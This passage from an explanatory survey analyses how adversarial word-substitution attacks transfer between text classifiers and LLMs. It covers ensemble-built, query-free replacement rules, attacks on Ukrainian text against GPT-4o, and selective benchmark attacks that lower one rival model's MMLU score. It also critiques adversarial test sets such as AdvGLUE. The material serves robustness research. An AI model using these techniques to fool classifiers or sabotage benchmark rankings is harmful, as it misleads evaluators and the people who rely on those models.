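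The diagonal in this table shows transfer between models of the same kind, whereas the IMDB table's diagonal shows direct attacks. Even between models of the same kind, more than half the texts failed. The BERT family was the hardest to fool with texts made on other architectures. Yuan and colleagues observe that BERT-type models spread their attention over more of the text, while the older networks tend to depend on a few keywords. That could also explain why BERT's texts fooled LSTMs nearly twice as often as LSTMs' texts fooled BERT, since an attack that has to disturb many words will probably hit the keywords too. But BERT also differs from the others in its tokenization and extensive pre-training, so attention is only one possible explanation.

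### Using several source models

A text that fools several different models seems more likely to fool the next one. Yuan and colleagues averaged the label scores of a small group of models and attacked the average as if it came from a single model. They chose the group with a genetic algorithm (a search over sets of models, separate from the genetic attack on texts) that maximized

f(S) = (1/|T|) × Σ max min r(s, t, a)

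Here r(s, t, a) is the transfer rate from source s to target t with attack a. For each target in the pool T, the formula takes the lower of each source's two attack rates (the min) and picks the highest of these in the group S (the max). It then averages the results over the targets. Suppose one source's attacks transfer to a target 40% of the time with PWWS and 30% with the genetic attack, and another's transfer 20% and 35% of the time. Their lower rates are 30% and 20%, so the group scores 30% for that target. Adding a source raises the group's score only if it does better than the existing members on some target, so the formula favors groups whose members are strong against different targets.

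Adversarial texts made against a group of models transferred better than texts made against one model, and in some cases better than texts made against a retrained copy of the target. Each model added to the group after the sixth helped less.

Yuan and colleagues then used a six-model group to compile a list of replacement rules for each label, such as "brilliant" to "brainy" in a positive review. They ordered the rules by how much each one moved the group's scores across the training data. An attacker can apply the list to a new text without querying any model. With up to 30% of the words changed, the success rates were:

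| Target | Rules, no queries | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 models, AG News | 69.0% | 69.1% | 82.4% |
| BERT, AG News | 33.0% | 33.2% | 65.5% |
| All 63 models, MR | 87.7% | 92.0% | 95.8% |
| BERT, MR | 58.3% | 78.5% | 92.8% |

The other two attacks queried each target about 100 to 500 times per text. On SNLI, rules made in the same way succeeded 68% to 74% of the time against three models that weren't used to make them. TextFooler succeeded about as often, using about 24 queries per pair.

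The rules seem to work partly because all the models learned the same accidental patterns from the training data. In MR, "flaws" is strongly associated with positive reviews and "flaw" with negative ones. Nothing about the two words justifies this difference, but any classifier trained on MR can learn it. A prompted model that never trained on MR's labels is less likely to make the same mistake, so these rates are probably a poor guide to how well the rules would work against one.

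SEP-Attack's success rates of 32% to 42% against prompted models on AG News are a better guide, but it sent ten texts per news item. If each text had a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, at least one of the ten would work about 40% of the time. An attacker who can try several texts may therefore succeed even if each one is unlikely to transfer.

### Differences between tasks, and GPT-4o in Ukrainian

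Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested whether texts made to fool one model, either by TextFooler or by their character-level attack Charmer, also fooled other models. Both attacks did considerably worse on the other models, and neither transferred clearly better. Transfer was easiest on MNLI and hardest on AG News.

Attacks may transfer more often on MNLI partly because some substitutions change the true label, and any competent model should then change its answer too. In a news item, the source model may not use some of the words that indicate the topic. The attack can then succeed without changing those words, and another model can still use them.

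Mudryi and Ignatenko (2025), in *Precision vs. Perturbation*, tested whether attacks on Ukrainian text transfer to GPT-4o. They fine-tuned three classifiers on each of three tasks: predicting the star ratings of reviews, identifying the topics of news headlines, and detecting manipulative Telegram posts. Then they adapted TextFooler and BERT-Attack to Ukrainian. Counter-fitted vectors don't exist for Ukrainian, and they found "not good" and "bad" among the nearest neighbors of "good" in ordinary vectors, so for TextFooler they used a synonym dictionary of 15,000 entries and a program that puts each synonym into the right grammatical form.

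They collected altered texts that had fooled the classifiers and gave GPT-4o both the original and the altered versions, with a few worked examples in the prompt:

| Attack | Task | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, altered | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Reviews | 44.0% | 29.0% | 15.0 |
| TextFooler | News | 61.8% | 61.0% | 0.8 |
| TextFooler | Telegram posts | 80.0% | 73.1% | 6.9 |
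| BERT-Attack | Reviews | 28.8% | 21.0% | 7.8 |
| BERT-Attack | News | 62.8% | 52.0% | 10.8 |
| BERT-Attack | Telegram posts | 72.0% | 64.2% | 7.8 |

The abstract gives the range of drops as 6.9 to 15.0 points, which leaves out the 0.8-point drop for TextFooler on news. With 600 texts per row, that drop is five texts and could easily be chance. The Telegram rows must be based on fewer than 600 posts, because the test set has only about 380 and the unrounded percentages aren't possible shares of 600.

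GPT-4o's accuracy on the original reviews was only 44% and 29% on a five-point scale, even though the source classifiers had rated all of these reviews correctly. GPT-4o probably separated adjacent ratings, such as four and five stars, differently from the reviewers. The fall from 28.8% to 21.0% ends close to the 20% expected from random guessing, so it provides little evidence about the effect of synonyms.

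Some of the drops may also have occurred because the replacements changed a text's meaning and GPT-4o classified the new text correctly. Mudryi and Ignatenko checked samples by hand and accepted only 38% to 51% of TextFooler's replacements and 36% to 42% of BERT-Attack's. One replacement changed Formula 1 "teams" into "commands", because the Ukrainian word has both senses. Another changed "very nice cookie" into "very nice milk", which is a different product, though the review is still positive. GPT-4o lost accuracy in every row, but the results don't show how much it would lose on valid texts alone.

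### Attacks meant to fool only one model

Poor transfer can be useful to an attacker. Someone who wanted to move a rival's model down a leaderboard could look for changes to the test questions that hurt only that model. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, tried this on MMLU with three open models of similar size. They gave BAE access to each model's probabilities for the options A to D and let it change the question and the instruction but not the options.

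They also ran a version with an added constraint. It rejects an altered question unless the target gets it wrong and both other models get it right. Accuracy was as follows, with the change in points in brackets:

| Attack | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| On Mistral | 47% (−12) | 68% (−6) | 64% (−5) |
| On Qwen2 | 51% (−8) | 52% (−22) | 60% (−9) |
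| On Llama | 53% (−6) | 69% (−5) | 53% (−16) |
| On Mistral, sparing the others | 46% (−13) | 74% (0) | 71% (+2) |
| On Qwen2, sparing the others | 51% (−8) | 47% (−27) | 40%* |
| On Llama, sparing the others | 44%* | 40%* | 32%* |

Ordinary BAE was already somewhat selective. The attack on Qwen2 lowered its score by 22 points and the other two models' scores by 8 and 9, so Qwen2 went from five points ahead of Llama to eight points behind. In Dubrovsky and colleagues' figures, the gap between the target and the other models is 6 to 14 points for BAE, although they write that the gap rarely exceeded 5 points without the constraint.

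The other models still lost a third to a half as much accuracy as the target model. Some of that loss probably comes from damage to the questions themselves, since BAE's replacement words often change the meaning.

The test used only 285 questions, five from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, so one percentage point is about three questions. Each measured accuracy has a sampling error of about five or six points.

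The starred cells are even less reliable because they cover only college chemistry. The paper reports a 29-point drop for Llama, but this compares its 40% on altered chemistry questions with its 69% on unaltered questions from all subjects. Chemistry may be harder than the other subjects. For a misspelling attack, the paper reports a starred score of 40% for Mistral and a drop of only 2 points, which implies a score of about 42% on the unaltered chemistry questions. Mistral's 44% in the table would then be a slight rise, not the 15-point drop the paper reports.

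That leaves the attack on Mistral as the only complete BAE test of the constraint among these three models. The constraint worked there, but partly because the attack tested every altered question on Qwen2 and Llama and kept only versions that both answered correctly. Their accuracy could therefore hardly fall and could even rise. A fourth model that wasn't used in this check might still have lost accuracy.

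A selective attack can also succeed by disrupting the format of the target's answer rather than exploiting a gap in its knowledge. Dubrovsky and colleagues found that some substitutions changed the answer field, for example from "Answer:" to "note". They let each model produce a single token and counted any reply without a valid letter as wrong. A model that responded to "note" with something other than a letter would have been marked wrong even if it knew the answer.

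They also attacked the largest model in each of three groups from the same family and tested the smaller ones on the same questions:

| Model | No attack | Ordinary BAE | BAE, sparing the smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B (target) | 69% | 52% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59% | 51% | 60% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45% | 42% | 45% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (target) | 59% | 42% | 48% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45% | 40% | 46% |
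| Qwen2-7B (target) | 74% | 69%? | 58% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 58% | 51% | 62% |

The figure with a question mark is probably a copying error. The earlier table has Qwen2-7B at 52% under the same attack, and 69% is its score when Llama-3.1-8B was the target.

Ordinary BAE shrank the 11B model's lead over the 3B model from ten points to one, and the constraint put the 3B model slightly ahead. This doesn't show that larger models are easier to fool, because every attack targeted the largest model in its group. Testing that would also require attacking the smaller models and measuring how the larger ones did. Transfer wasn't obviously greater between models of the same family. When the 11B model lost 17 points to the attack aimed at it, the 3B model lost 8, a proportion within the range for the unrelated models.

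### Old adversarial texts as a test set

AdvGLUE (2021) and AdvGLUE++ (2023, part of the DecodingTrust benchmark) are fixed collections of adversarial texts. To build them, researchers attack a few source models, keep the texts that fool them and filter out those whose meaning has changed. Anyone can then measure a new model's accuracy on the remaining texts. This takes far less work than attacking every model separately, and all models face the same texts. But for any model that wasn't a source, the test measures how well attacks on other models transfer to it.

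Choosing test texts because they fooled a source model also biases the ranking of models by robustness. Suppose an attack makes 1,000 texts, and models A and B are equally robust, with 300 texts fooling each of them and 100 fooling both. On the 300 texts that fooled A, A has an accuracy of 0% and B has 67%. On the 300 that fooled B, the scores are reversed.

The AG News results from Yuan and colleagues show the same reversal. Texts made against LSTMs fooled other LSTMs 45% of the time and CNNs 35%, so CNNs look more robust. Texts made against CNNs fooled other CNNs 44% of the time and LSTMs 34%, so LSTMs look more robust. These figures exclude direct attacks, so leaving the source model out of the ranking isn't enough, because other models of the same type are also at a disadvantage.

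Drawing texts from many unrelated sources would reduce the bias. Researchers should also test each model on the original texts, as Mudryi and Ignatenko did, because a low score may just mean that the model does the task poorly even without an attack. Even with both steps, a transfer test can still miss a model's weakness to direct attack. In the IMDB experiment, BERT-Attack succeeded 86% of the time when aimed at LLaMA, but reviews made against the other four source models fooled LLaMA about 12% of the time on average, so a test set built from those reviews would have made it look robust.
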